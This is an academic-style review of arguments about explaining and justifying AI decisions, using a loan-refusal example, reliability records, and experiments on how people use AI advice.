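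Another of their examples depends on an explanation even more directly. A hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, then finds that it has refused Black patients four times as often as White patients. The policy may be justified if White patients are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. The hospital has to know why the disparity arose before it can say whether the policy is justified, and it can't learn that from a list of normative reasons.

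The first two premises also depend on what counts as a motivating reason. Babic and colleagues treat such reasons as causes. If the reason for an output is whatever caused it, a faithful explanation would supply that reason. LIME and SHAP fall short because they only approximate the model, but that is a fault in those particular methods, and Babic and colleagues still favour models simple enough to read. If a motivating reason has to be something an agent had in mind, a model may have none. But then the premise excludes explanations of models by definition, as it would exclude explanations of earthquakes, and an auditor does not need the term "motivating reason" to ask whether race lowered Tom's position.

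A related paper, *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026), puts less weight on motives and considers what people hope to gain from transparency, including fair procedures, trustworthy systems and the ability to contest decisions and plan around them. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that justifiability serves all of these aims better than transparency does. They define justifiability as an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. On this definition the algorithm contributes to the justification, but Babic and colleagues want people to justify decisions, because facts and surveys of public opinion cannot settle which moral principle should take priority.

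### Reasons that people reconstruct afterwards

People also give reasons that did not motivate them. Babic and colleagues point out that a US appeals court reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion, not what really drove her. If those reasons are sound, her decision normally stands, even though she may be a former prosecutor who favours the police. If human decisions can be justified in this way, it seems unfair to demand the true inner workings of a machine.

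Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, defend a version of this view called the universal inscrutability argument. They argue that nobody knows in mechanistic detail how brains or language models reach legal decisions, so the law should require adequate justifying reasons from both, as it already does from officials. They are responding to Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who hold that administrative law is concerned with the reasons an official actually considered, and that people, unlike opaque models, can be asked for these. Slosser and Olsen reply that an official speaks for an institution, so she has to reconstruct the institution's reasons, and her private motives are irrelevant.

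Babic and colleagues are right that a reason can justify a decision even if someone thought of it afterwards, so being post hoc isn't enough to rule out a justification. But how the decision was actually made can still matter, because some norms, such as rules against bribes or racial discrimination, govern the process itself. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeals court, however good the judge's opinion was.

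Reasons given by an institution also differ from a paragraph attached to a model's output because they can constrain the institution's later decisions. Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant that the lender refuses anyone on her income who owes more than 8,000 euros. She can then ask about a colleague who earns the same, owes 9,500 and got a loan. Even if the officer made up the rule to defend his decision, he now has to follow it or withdraw it. A written justification has no such effect on a model unless somebody compares it with the model's later decisions and corrects the model when they conflict. Babic and colleagues value justifications partly because even a false one commits the decision-maker to a statement that others can examine.

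Slosser and Olsen suggest judging machine-written reasons with something like a Turing test, which the reasons pass if they are as good as a person's. This test is weak for their own purposes because they want institutions to guard against persuasive but false explanations, which are the ones most likely to pass.

Comparing AI with people can support stricter rules as well as looser ones. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Da Silva, 2023) reports the complaint that requiring explainable AI in medicine is arbitrary when doctors' own decisions are often opaque. It also describes a political response to the critics, that people are entitled to reasons for decisions that affect their vital interests. If so, doctors' opaque decisions are a problem too. Slosser and Olsen themselves note that the human habit of inventing flattering reasons is a major part of why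 the law requires officials to give reasons that others can review.

### Legal reasons and statistical ones

Górski reaches a similar conclusion from lending practice. He argues that engineers developed technical explanations for their own use, and that a customer needs information she can act on, which a list of weights doesn't provide. He cites studies in which lawyers struggled to make sense of text that software had highlighted as important to its classification. He concludes from this that a right to explanation has to include a legal justification.

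These premises show that a lender shouldn't send customers raw Shapley values, but not that the information in those values has no place in a justification. In one of Górski's own examples, an explanation attributes 40% of an applicant's rejection to her age, which is 55. He notes that she could use this in court as evidence of age discrimination. A fact from the context of discovery would then be a premise in a legal argument.

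Górski wants a lender to justify a refusal much as a judge justifies a ruling. He draws on European guidelines under which a lender should tell people which categories of data it uses, why they are pertinent, how it builds a profile, why the profile is relevant and how it affects the decision. An attribution cannot show why the data are pertinent or why the profile is relevant. The EU's consumer credit directive helps address these questions by requiring lenders to use relevant and accurate financial information, and no more than is necessary for the loan. A refusal based on incorrect financial information would breach the accuracy requirement. A lender that searched ten years of bank statements before a 300-euro loan might breach the necessity requirement, even if every figure were correct and the attribution were faithful.

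In the loan case, a letter justifying the refusal might read: "You owe 9,000 euros, which we have confirmed with your creditor. For a loan of this size we refuse anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is 0.60 or lower, because our losses would exceed our interest. With your debts and income, your estimate is 0.56." This is far more useful than a row of decimals, but its last sentence has to be true. If the estimate came from her postcode, the letter's argument is still reasonable, but the lender has not shown that the refusal follows from her debts and income.

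Górski thinks language models could write such letters from the case file and the output of explanation software, with a layer of logical rules to keep the letters accurate. A lender could test such a system by asking it for one letter justifying an applicant's rejection and another justifying the same applicant's approval. If the second letter is as convincing as the first, neither is much evidence that the decision was right.

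Engelfriet (2025) makes a more ambitious version of the argument in *An Uninterpretable Right*. He argues that legal explanations presuppose that people can understand the causes of a decision and that norms support it, and that most machine-learning systems cannot meaningfully provide either. He concludes that counterfactual explanations fail to close the gap between statistical inference and legitimate authority. He proposes a four-part "legitimacy bridge" for assessing whether an explanation is legally adequate, and accepts that explanations can still help people audit systems.

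The presuppositions about norms and causes need separate treatment. No system, including a brain, provides norms merely by operating. The lender or the legislature has to provide them, so this half of the mismatch is again a missing premise. Causes are more difficult. The sentence about 7,500 euros correctly states what would have changed the model's estimate, but it doesn't show that paying off 1,500 euros would make her any more likely to repay a new loan. The model has learned that people with large debts default more often, which doesn't establish that her debt would cause her to default. A judge who hears "she cannot afford it" may take this as a fact about her, when it is a fact about people with similar files. But a human loan officer who is wary of heavy debtors relies on the same kind of generalisation, so the difference is between statistical and individual evidence, not between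 machines and lawyers.

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) describes programs that reason in a more legal form, by constructing arguments and weighing them against each other. In one approach, the program represents past cases as sets of facts and follows their outcomes unless the new case differs significantly. It can then cite a precedent, or compare two cases to show which facts led to different results. A lender could use such a program to tell our applicant which earlier refusals her case resembles and why her colleague's approval doesn't help her. If the program makes the decision, its argument also explains how the decision was made, and the supposed mismatch disappears. If a neural network makes the decision and the program only finds suitable precedents, the lender has another post-hoc explanation to check.

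### Permission before the act

In a series of working papers, Geßler argues that explanations come too late. Language models can give different outputs for the same input, and their outputs are hard to trace to a source, so people assign responsibility after something has gone wrong. *From Explainability to System Language* calls the hope that explanations could fix this a categorical mistake:

1. An operator can account for a system's act only if something settled beforehand whether the system was permitted to act.
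2. An explanation interprets the act afterwards.
3. An interpretation cannot make an act permitted if it was not permitted at the time.
4. So explanations cannot provide accountability.

The proposed remedy is a vocabulary that machines can read and enforce. It includes terms for the point where an output becomes an action, the sources behind it, and the states in which the system must not decide.

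The third premise is true. If a bank required a second signature before closing an account and nobody signed, no later report can supply the signature. But "permitted" can mean either that someone authorised the act or that the act was permissible. A passer-by who breaks a car window to rescue a child from the heat has no authorisation, but by describing the facts as they were, he can still show afterwards that he acted rightly. His account lets other people judge his reasons for breaking the window, which existed before he gave it.

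The first premise also confuses accountability with control. Bovens defines accountability as an actor giving an account to a forum, which can judge past conduct. An actor who had no permission has more to answer for. Explanations can also come in advance. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) proposes placing a Bayesian network, an explicit map of how facts make each other more or less probable, between a generative model and its output. People could inspect and dispute the map before the system draws any conclusion from it. Geßler's argument therefore shows a gap in principle only where a rule requires prior authorisation, not for justification or accountability in general.

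Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, turns a similar idea into a formal rule called the Right-to-Act protocol. (Lavi uses "legitimacy" for the fitness of a single decision to be carried out, not for the standing of an authority.) Let a be a proposed action and C₁ to Cₙ the conditions it must meet, each equal to 1 if met and 0 if not. Then

D(a) = ALLOW if Cᵢ(a) = 1 for every i, and NON-ACTION otherwise

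Non-action can mean waiting, asking for information or passing the case to a person. Lavi contrasts this rule with a system that adds up weighted signals, S(a) = Σ wᵢxᵢ(a), and acts if the total reaches a threshold θ. In his example, an online platform considers suspending an account because of automated flags, similarity to known abuse, a confident model and earlier suspicious activity. If each signal has a weight of 0.25 and their values are 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.85, the score is 0.90, and with a threshold of 0.80 the platform suspends the account. Under Lavi's rule, the platform would also have to verify the context, however high the score, because the flags might come from a coordinated campaign against the user or from someone who had taken over her device.

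Lavi presents a proof that no scoring system can guarantee this result, whatever its weights, but that claim is too strong. If the context check has a weight of 5, the four other signals have a weight of 1 each and the threshold is 6, the others can total only 4, so no case can pass without the check. Lavi holds that removing trade-offs turns a score into a set of constraints. That usage is reasonable, but the theorem then shows little more than that a rule without trade-offs differs from a rule with them.

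The more serious difficulty is that Lavi leaves the conditions undefined. His examples include sufficient evidence, proportionality, authority and justification itself, so someone still has to decide what counts as a justification and defend the answer. In the loan case, the protocol would check two premises from the table before the lender replies: that the debt must be hers and that women and men must face the same limit. This is an improvement because it could spare the applicant a wrongful refusal, but it changes only when the lender applies the premises, not where they come from. Non-action is harmless when a user's account stays open during a review, but an applicant who needs money by Friday may lose as much from a delay as from a refusal.

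### Reasoning that nobody can follow

The arguments so far concern systems that people could understand with better methods or fuller access. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers a superintelligent system that governs people and whose reasoning they could not follow even with full access to it. On this view, power over people needs a justification that they can assess, and they cannot assess one that consists of reasoning they cannot follow. The paper regards this incomprehensibility as a structural failure of legitimacy, unlike ordinary opacity, which disclosure can cure. Restricting the system to reasoning that people can follow would remove the advantage that made it attractive as a ruler.

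This would be a gap in principle. Adding a norm could not fill it, because people would have no usable explanation to add the norm to. But the argument depends on a prediction about future systems, and the loan model, with its three inputs, is far from being that hard to explain.

A less extreme version may already apply. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares cases of AI governance and finds that, as systems become more capable, the main obstacle to legitimacy shifts from company secrecy to the limited capacity of overseers. Regulators often rely on knowing enough to discuss a system seriously with its developers, even if they couldn't build one. That knowledge becomes inadequate as systems become harder to understand. People normally decide which expert to trust by comparing her with other experts, but according to the paper, it is doubtful that any community of human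 experts can serve as the standard for the most advanced AI.

The gap can also widen on the human side. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns that a society that delegates its thinking could lose the people who can recognise an incomplete proof or notice that a problem has been translated incorrectly into formal language. But its example from mathematics also suggests that people can have good reason to accept a result without following the reasoning behind it. A computer can check every step of a proof too long for anyone to read, though people must still understand the theorem's statement well enough to know that it is the one they wanted to prove.

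The philosopher Joseph Raz gives a similar reply about authority, and *Cognitive Comparability* treats this reply as the most promising defence of rule by AI. On his service conception, an authority is legitimate if people comply better with reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. They don't have to be able to reconstruct its reasoning, just as a patient can have good grounds for following a doctor whose diagnosis he could not have made.

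Someone still has to show that people do better by obeying the system. This is possible for repayment estimates, because borrowers eventually repay or default, though how far such a record can replace an explanation is a separate problem. It is much harder for a decision about how to divide kidneys between old and young patients, since no later event will show which division was right. People would have to assess the reasons for the decision, so reasoning they can't understand is a greater threat to decisions about contested values than to predictions.

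### Defeating a justification

The sports car rule shows that understanding a system can be enough to condemn it. Babic and colleagues accept this in a footnote, saying that learning how a system works can be sufficient for distrust. An explanation can therefore undermine a justification even if it could not have provided one.

Suppose a refusal is justified only if the file is accurate, every factor is permissible, the model is reliable, the limit is fair and the lender followed the proper procedure. An explanation showing that the model used a forbidden factor is then enough to establish that the refusal was unjustified, but one showing only permissible factors supports just one of the five conditions. Both conclusions also depend on a norm, because someone has to have decided which factors are forbidden.

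Finding a forbidden factor defeats the lender's justification, but the refusal itself may still be defensible. Suppose the applicant's surname had lowered her score from 0.58 to 0.56. She would have fallen short of the 0.60 threshold anyway, so the lender could argue that it would have refused her regardless. It could not argue this if her surname had lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.56. Even in the first case, the lender treated her worse because of her surname, which a norm against such treatment would prohibit whatever the outcome. Similarly, the bribed judge acted wrongly even if her verdict happens to be correct.

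Doubts about faithfulness widen the asymmetry, because a method that finds no forbidden factor may have missed one. A lender should therefore stop and investigate when an explanation looks suspicious, and still run other checks when it doesn't.

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, make practical use of the asymmetry. They want institutions to publish the norms that guide a system, together with a record of whether it follows them. If an organisation promises a race-neutral algorithm and an applicant sees signs of racial bias in her result, she should be able to trigger a review. The explanation would help her show that the system had breached the published norm.

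Kolářová and Schmude illustrate the idea with a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use for rating jobseekers' prospects, until its deployment was halted in 2020. One of their two sample information sheets gives arguments for and against the view that a wrong rating could harm a jobseeker. The other lists the ethical principles that the agency says guided the design. They acknowledge that the list would benefit from a further sheet on whether the system met those principles. Without one, a jobseeker couldn't tell whether the agency had followed them.

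Some explanations come close to justifying a decision. Kolářová and Schmude borrow a division of automated decisions into those that apply written rules, those that imitate past human decisions and those that pursue a chosen target, such as predicting crime. If a program grants housing benefit to everyone below a certain income, a faithful explanation will include the rule and the claimant's income. An official who accepts the rule and has checked the income needs little else to justify the decision. If a model imitates past decisions, the justification also depends on whether the earlier officials decided well. With a model trained to predict repayment, the norm lies mainly in the choice of repayment as the target and 0.60 as the limit. Someone at the lender made both choices before the applicant applied, and no attribution of her estimate will include the reasons for them.

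## Justifying the use of a system nobody can explain

Lenders and hospitals can keep a record of how often their models are right. Some philosophers think a good enough record makes explanation unnecessary.

### The case from reliability

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists discovered, in the 1970s, how it relieves pain. They had good reason to prescribe it because they had seen it work. The bioethicist Alex John London defended opaque AI on similar grounds in 2019. As Buijsman (2026) summarises the argument in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, medicine has often had no theory of why its treatments work, and London sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. He also argues that where doctors don't understand the underlying causes, choosing an explainable model over a more accurate one could leave diseases undetected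 and put patients through unnecessary tests.

The strength of the analogy with drugs depends on the evidence for the model. A drug trial tests the treatment itself by giving the drug to some patients and not to others, then comparing how many in each group recover. A model's test set measures how well it predicts, and a hospital can act on accurate predictions without making anyone healthier. To get evidence comparable to a drug trial's, the hospital would have to compare outcomes for patients treated with and without the model's help.

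*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends opaque medical systems with a theory of justified belief called computational reliabilism. The theory adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A doctor could then be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose because a reliable system recommended it, even if nobody can say how the system chose it.

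The theory requires more than a high score. Durán (2025) states it more fully in *Beyond transparency*, defining a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time and saying that people should judge this by "reliability indicators". Some indicators concern technical performance, such as validation against real cases. Others concern how well the system fits established knowledge of its subject, and whether other experts have tested it, replicated its results and debated it.

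To show why a high score isn't enough, Durán discusses a neural network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 ID photos and reported a score of 0.954. Durán reads this as the share of faces classified correctly, but strictly it is the chance that the network ranks a random criminal above a random non-criminal. When they retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result was not just memorisation. Durán still calls the system unreliable, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects it to the distance between someone's eyes.

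That verdict is sensible. Reaching it doesn't require looking inside the network, but it does require knowing what the inputs are and what the labels mean, so even this theory needs a good deal of transparency about the system. Durán also concedes in a footnote that supporters of post-hoc explanation could use such explanations to show that the network ignored whatever is scientifically relevant. Explanations can therefore be part of the evidence for or against reliability. The theory is least helpful when indicators conflict, because Durán leaves open how to weigh them. For example, it gives no clear answer to a lender whose model predicts well from inputs that no economist can connect to repayment.

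According to Buijsman, the philosopher Maya Krishnan's 2020 paper *Against interpretability* rejects three reasons for demanding that AI systems be interpretable. The first is that decision-makers need a justification for believing an output, but she argues that the system's reliability provides one. The second is the risk of discrimination. She argues that the distribution of outcomes is enough to reveal bias, and that developers can correct it without interpreting the model. The third is that people need to combine their own judgment with the model's output, but she argues that for this they only need to know which features the model used.

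She is right that a lender can detect discrimination without inspecting the model, by comparing approval rates for men and women. But the comparison doesn't reveal what caused a disparity, which the hospital in the flu example needed to know. Her suggestion about combining judgments looks weaker, since Buijsman notes that in experiments, showing people which features mattered has done little to improve their decisions.

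### Believing an output and acting on it

Suppose computational reliabilism is correct and a doctor is justified in believing that a certain dose gives the patient the best chance of survival. The patient may still prefer a lower dose with milder side effects. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) calls this a gap between epistemic justification, which concerns belief, and normative justification, which concerns action. The paper credits Durán and Jongsma with recognising that a claim about epistemic justification does not settle the ethical question.

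The loan case shows how the same belief can support opposite actions. Suppose the lender earns 1,000 euros if a loan is repaid and loses 1,500 if the borrower defaults. If p is the chance of repayment, lending is profitable on average when

1,000p − 1,500(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 0.60

This would explain the lender's limit. Our applicant's estimate is 0.56, so a loan to her would lose an average of 100 euros. Suppose a public lender also counts 500 euros of benefit to each borrower who repays. Its limit would be 0.50, so it would approve her. Both lenders have the same estimate of her chance of repaying, and neither could learn from a perfect record of reliability whose benefits to count.

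Buijsman thinks the arguments from reliability depend on an unstated view of justice, under which a procedure is just if it leads to the right outcome often enough. John Rawls called this imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial, the usual example, sometimes convicts an innocent person, but the verdict can still be justified if the court consistently followed a procedure that usually convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. A lender could defend wrongly refusing an applicant in the same way, but it would first have to show what its errors are, who suffers them and how much they matter.

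### What a record of reliability has to contain

A hypothetical example shows how much an overall accuracy figure can conceal. A lender tests its old system and a proposed replacement on the same 1,000 people. Of these, 800 have long credit histories and 200 have short ones, perhaps because they are young or new to the country. The lender loses 1,500 euros on each default and 1,000 euros in income each time it refuses someone who would have repaid.

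| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 800 (80%) | 820 (82%) |
| Errors among 800 people with long histories | 160 (20%) | 120 (15%) |
| Errors among 200 people with short histories | 40 (20%) | 60 (30%) |
| Approvals of people who default | 80 | 140 |
| Refusals of people who would have repaid | 120 | 40 |
| Cost of errors to the lender | 240,000 euros | 250,000 euros |

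The new system is more accurate overall, but it makes 50% more errors about people with short histories. It also costs the lender more, because it makes fewer wrongful refusals but more wrongful approvals, which are more expensive for the lender. Whether it is worse depends on whose costs count. If each wrongful refusal also costs the applicant 1,000 euros, the combined cost is 360,000 euros for the old system and 290,000 for the new one.

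The lender therefore has to report errors by group and by type, and defend the weight it gives them. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) includes both requirements in a longer list of reliability indicators. The list also covers whether the system predicts the right thing, whether anyone has validated it under the conditions where people will use it, and whether it communicates its uncertainty or declines to answer when it should.

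Validation is harder for the lender than it looks in the table. The lender knows who defaulted among the people it approved, but it never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. To fill in the row on wrongful refusals, it would have to lend to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, and accept the losses. Otherwise, it has tested the model only on people it approved, while intending to use it to judge all applicants.

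An AI system's record of success in one place may not predict its performance in another. Durán describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and had some success in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched local doctors' best judgments. This disagreement doesn't prove that the system was wrong, but hospitals in those countries could not rely on its American record.

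The record also has to cover the whole decision process. If loan officers can overrule the model, the lender should measure how often the officers and the model together get it right. Ferrario and colleagues warn against judging this accuracy only by comparing it with that of the officers or the model alone. If an officer is right 60% of the time and the model 65%, together they might reach 70%, which is better than either but may still be unacceptable.

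Finally, the lender has to keep checking, because it may update the model, its officers may become careless, and the people who apply may change. Ferrario and colleagues recommend tracking performance after deployment, reporting incidents, and telling users when a new version behaves differently. A lender that makes five-year loans can watch for missed payments in the first few months, but it may have replaced the model by the time it knows how all the loans turned out.

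### The interest in understanding decisions about oneself

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a model for evaluating teachers, and used it to help decide whom to fire. Fired teachers could find nobody to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. Proof that the ratings were accurate would not have fully answered her, because teachers would still not have known what the city expected of them or how to challenge a mistake.

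In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) uses this case to argue that people have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to be able to influence the rules that govern them, plan their lives to meet those rules, and hold decision-makers accountable for mistakes and unfairness. This interest is strong when people are subject to a hierarchy they cannot reasonably avoid, which can include a private company that distributes important goods.

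For this interest to support a right, explanations must protect it better than the alternatives do, without imposing a burden that anyone could reasonably reject. Vredenburgh argues that they meet both conditions, but she means different explanations from those that LIME or SHAP produces. A decision-maker should state the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, or for applying it in this case. It should also tell people what generally helps them to satisfy the rule. The lender would have to say that it refuses anyone at or below 0.60 because its losses would exceed the interest it earned, and tell applicants what tends to make borrowers more likely to repay. Vredenburgh distinguishes this from a counterfactual about the model, such as the sentence about 7,500 euros. A rule together with the reasons for it is a justification, so her right to explanation is partly a right to justification.

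Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need explanations as well as evidence of unfairness. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people with the same evidence would not have known they had grounds to complain. Someone turned down because of her credit score, for example, may not realise that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. The argument is persuasive, but Behm's father filed the complaint without an explanation. The case therefore supports giving people expert help at least as strongly as it supports giving them reasons, and Vredenburgh also wants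 free experts to be available.

Other philosophers appeal to autonomy. Buijsman cites Vaassen, who argues that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals, and Chan, who argues that doctors cannot respect patients' autonomy without being able to explain a diagnosis. Lazar's argument from democratic legitimacy is similar. These arguments would still apply if an opaque system produced the same outcomes as an explainable one, because people would have less control over how those outcomes were reached. Publishing the system's goals, error rates and known biases would restore some of this control by helping people object to the system as a whole, but an applicant who thinks a lender misjudged her would still have little basis for challenging the decision.

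Vredenburgh recognises that a detailed explanation may be too complex to use, a simple one may leave out what matters, and writing a personal one for everybody would cost too much. She proposes general descriptions of the rules, so that institutions can keep the benefits of a complex model and use simpler rules to explain its decisions. Her example is an Australian program that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Anyone who knows this rule can see that someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for six months and nothing for the other six would wrongly appear to have earned 1,000 a fortnight all year, including while she was entitled to benefits.

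But the Australian program actually followed that simple rule. If a lender uses a simpler rule to describe a neural network's decisions, the description may be wrong about the applicant who needs the explanation. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Vredenburgh accepts some inaccuracy but demands clearer explanations and more expert support when a decision imposes harms or concerns something people are entitled to. That seems the right direction, but the people with the most at stake would then need the kind of accuracy that a simplified rule is least able to guarantee.

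### When explaining costs accuracy

In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz argue that the interest in self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation. An explanation serves this interest only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (somebody else can check it). They argue that, for people as well as AI systems, both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended settings, where decision-makers have to discover what makes a good choice as they go along. Requiring full explanations everywhere would therefore make decisions worse. Véliz was one of the critics who warned against black-box medicine in 2021. She and Cordasco still think that legality, fairness or trust can make an explanation obligatory.

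The conflict might arise when a laboratory hires a researcher. If the laboratory publishes its criteria, say ten papers and five years' experience, a rejected candidate can check whether it applied them. But it would then have to turn away someone with three papers and an idea that nobody on the hiring committee had thought to look for. If it lets the committee consider such ideas, it may hire better people, but its reasons will be harder to state in advance and harder for others to check.

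This objection exposes a weakness in Vredenburgh's answer to the worry that explainability reduces accuracy. Her simple rules preserve accuracy because the complex model still makes the decision, but the rules may then misdescribe that model. Making the model follow the rules would fix this but could reduce accuracy. The objection is much less serious for the loan, because the lender decides in advance that it wants borrowers who repay, and later finds out whether they did. Readable models also remain competitive in credit scoring. More generally, Buijsman cites several empirical studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. An argument that depends on open-ended settings therefore does little to justify lenders' use of models nobody can explain.

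*No right to an explanation* argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023) argues that the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends evaluating the systems by their outcomes. That evaluation relies on a record of reliability, which must meet all the requirements above.

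### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Buijsman argues that even people who care only about outcomes have reason to want explanations. The accuracy of the final decisions can differ from the model's accuracy, because people often ignore good advice from a system or follow bad advice. Institutions also improve by correcting mistakes, which is harder if nobody can find out why a mistake happened. But he thinks current methods can't explain opaque systems well enough, so strictly requiring explanations would keep these systems out of all high-risk decisions, including those they could improve.

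His solution is to require an explanation of the final decision. An opaque system may contribute to that decision, as long as people can explain the decision without referring to the system's output. This counts against systems whose output is nearly the same as the decision, such as one that produces a risk score that an official merely approves.

In Buijsman's health insurance example, a system scores incoming claims. The company automatically pays those with high scores and checks some of them to make sure the system remains accurate. An employee examines the other claims without AI and can give reasons for each rejection. In another example, a system for suspected sepsis suggests possible diagnoses and further tests, and doctors make the diagnosis from test results they understand.

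The lender in our case fails Buijsman's test. Its model gave the applicant 0.56, below the limit of 0.60, so it refused her loan. Suppose it instead copies the insurer, approving everyone above 0.60 automatically and sending the rest to a loan officer who doesn't see the estimates. He checks the applicant's debt with her creditor and refuses her under a rule against lending to people on her income who owe more than 8,000 euros. He can explain this refusal fully, and she can dispute the debt or the rule.

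One drawback is that the officer may judge worse than the model. If he decides 400 applications and gets 25% wrong, compared with 20% for the model, the lender makes 20 more mistakes. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results overall, its outcomes are no reason to reject it. The case for using the officer would then depend on autonomy and on people's ability to challenge decisions. The officer may also guess that every applicant he sees had a low score, unless the lender mixes in some with high scores.

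A deeper problem appears when our applicant asks why her colleague, who earns the same and owes 9,500 euros, got a loan. The model approved the colleague's application without the officer seeing it, so an honest answer would have to explain the model, which nobody can do. Buijsman says that approved insurance claims need no contesting, which is reasonable if the company can pay every valid claim. But a lender with a limited budget, or a hospital with too few kidneys, gives one person something that another then cannot have. The people it refuses have an interest in how it chose the people it approved.

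Unfair treatment can also enter at the automatic stage. Suppose two groups of 100 applicants are equally likely to repay, but the model approves 90 from one group and 60 from the other. The officer then approves half of the applicants the model passes to him, which brings the totals to 95 and 80. He may have treated both groups identically and given all 25 refused applicants a true and sensible reason. The difference comes entirely from the model, and only a comparison of approval rates would reveal it. Under this design, the lender needs to explain its refusals and keep a record, broken down by group, of how reliable its automatic approvals are.

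The sepsis system suggests a better arrangement. The lender could use the model to recommend which facts to verify, and have officers decide every application under the same published rules. For our applicant, the model might recommend confirming that the 9,000 euros is hers. The officer could also answer her question about her colleague, because an officer would have had to apply the 8,000-euro rule to him too. The lender would pay for many more hours of officers' time, and it would still need to check that the model doesn't send one group's files for extra scrutiny more often than another's.

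## How explanations change what people decide and accept

When a person makes the final decision, the result depends on how well they use the model's advice. A loan officer should follow correct recommendations and overrule wrong ones, and lenders provide explanations in the hope that officers can tell which are which. Lenders also give explanations to applicants, who may accept a refusal more readily once they know how the lender decided. Researchers have tested both effects.

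### Advice without explanations

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer. The half who saw the answer without any explanation were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% after seeing it.

Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that the system, which was 86% accurate in general, was right about only half of them. On a question with two possible answers, such advice is no better than a coin toss, so there was no reason to expect it to raise the score. Buijsman nevertheless cites the result as a case of people ignoring good advice.

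Participants could hardly tell good advice from bad. They changed their minds 29.6% of the time when they were wrong and the system was right, and 28.1% of the time when they were right and the system was wrong.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on mathematical ability, and checked their decisions against the applicants' real test scores. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had an AI aid that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% or almost always, and they knew how accurate their aid was. None of the aids explained its recommendations.

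| | No AI | 75% aid | 85% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did worse with the better aid because they stopped paying attention. The difference in time spent is clear, but the difference in correct decisions is one percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the difference in the confidence-weighted score is borderline. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the finding would replicate. He adds that recruiters with the 85% aid would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it, so using their own judgment lowered their accuracy by about ten points. He advises removing people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That makes sense when a test score determines who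 was right, but a loan officer may also have to notice that a debt belongs to someone else, which the model cannot detect.

People can also follow advice too readily, a tendency called automation bias. Buijsman describes an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people playing a financial game followed advice because it came from an AI, even when it contradicted their own assessment. In another, by Yin and colleagues, people agreed with a model 81% of the time if they believed it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time if they believed it was only 60% accurate.

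### Whether explanations improve the decision

The other half of Schemmer and colleagues' participants saw LIME explanations, which highlighted the words that counted most towards the system's answer. They switched to the system's answer 38.9% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and 30.6% of the time when it was wrong and they were right. This gap of 8.3 points compares with 1.5 points in the group without explanations. Their accuracy rose from 53.9% when they answered alone to 56.3% after the advice. This change was significantly better than the change in the group without explanations, but the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

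Most studies find smaller benefits or none. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help, but only slightly better than people given the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the real benefit may be smaller still. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar past cases) made no significant difference.

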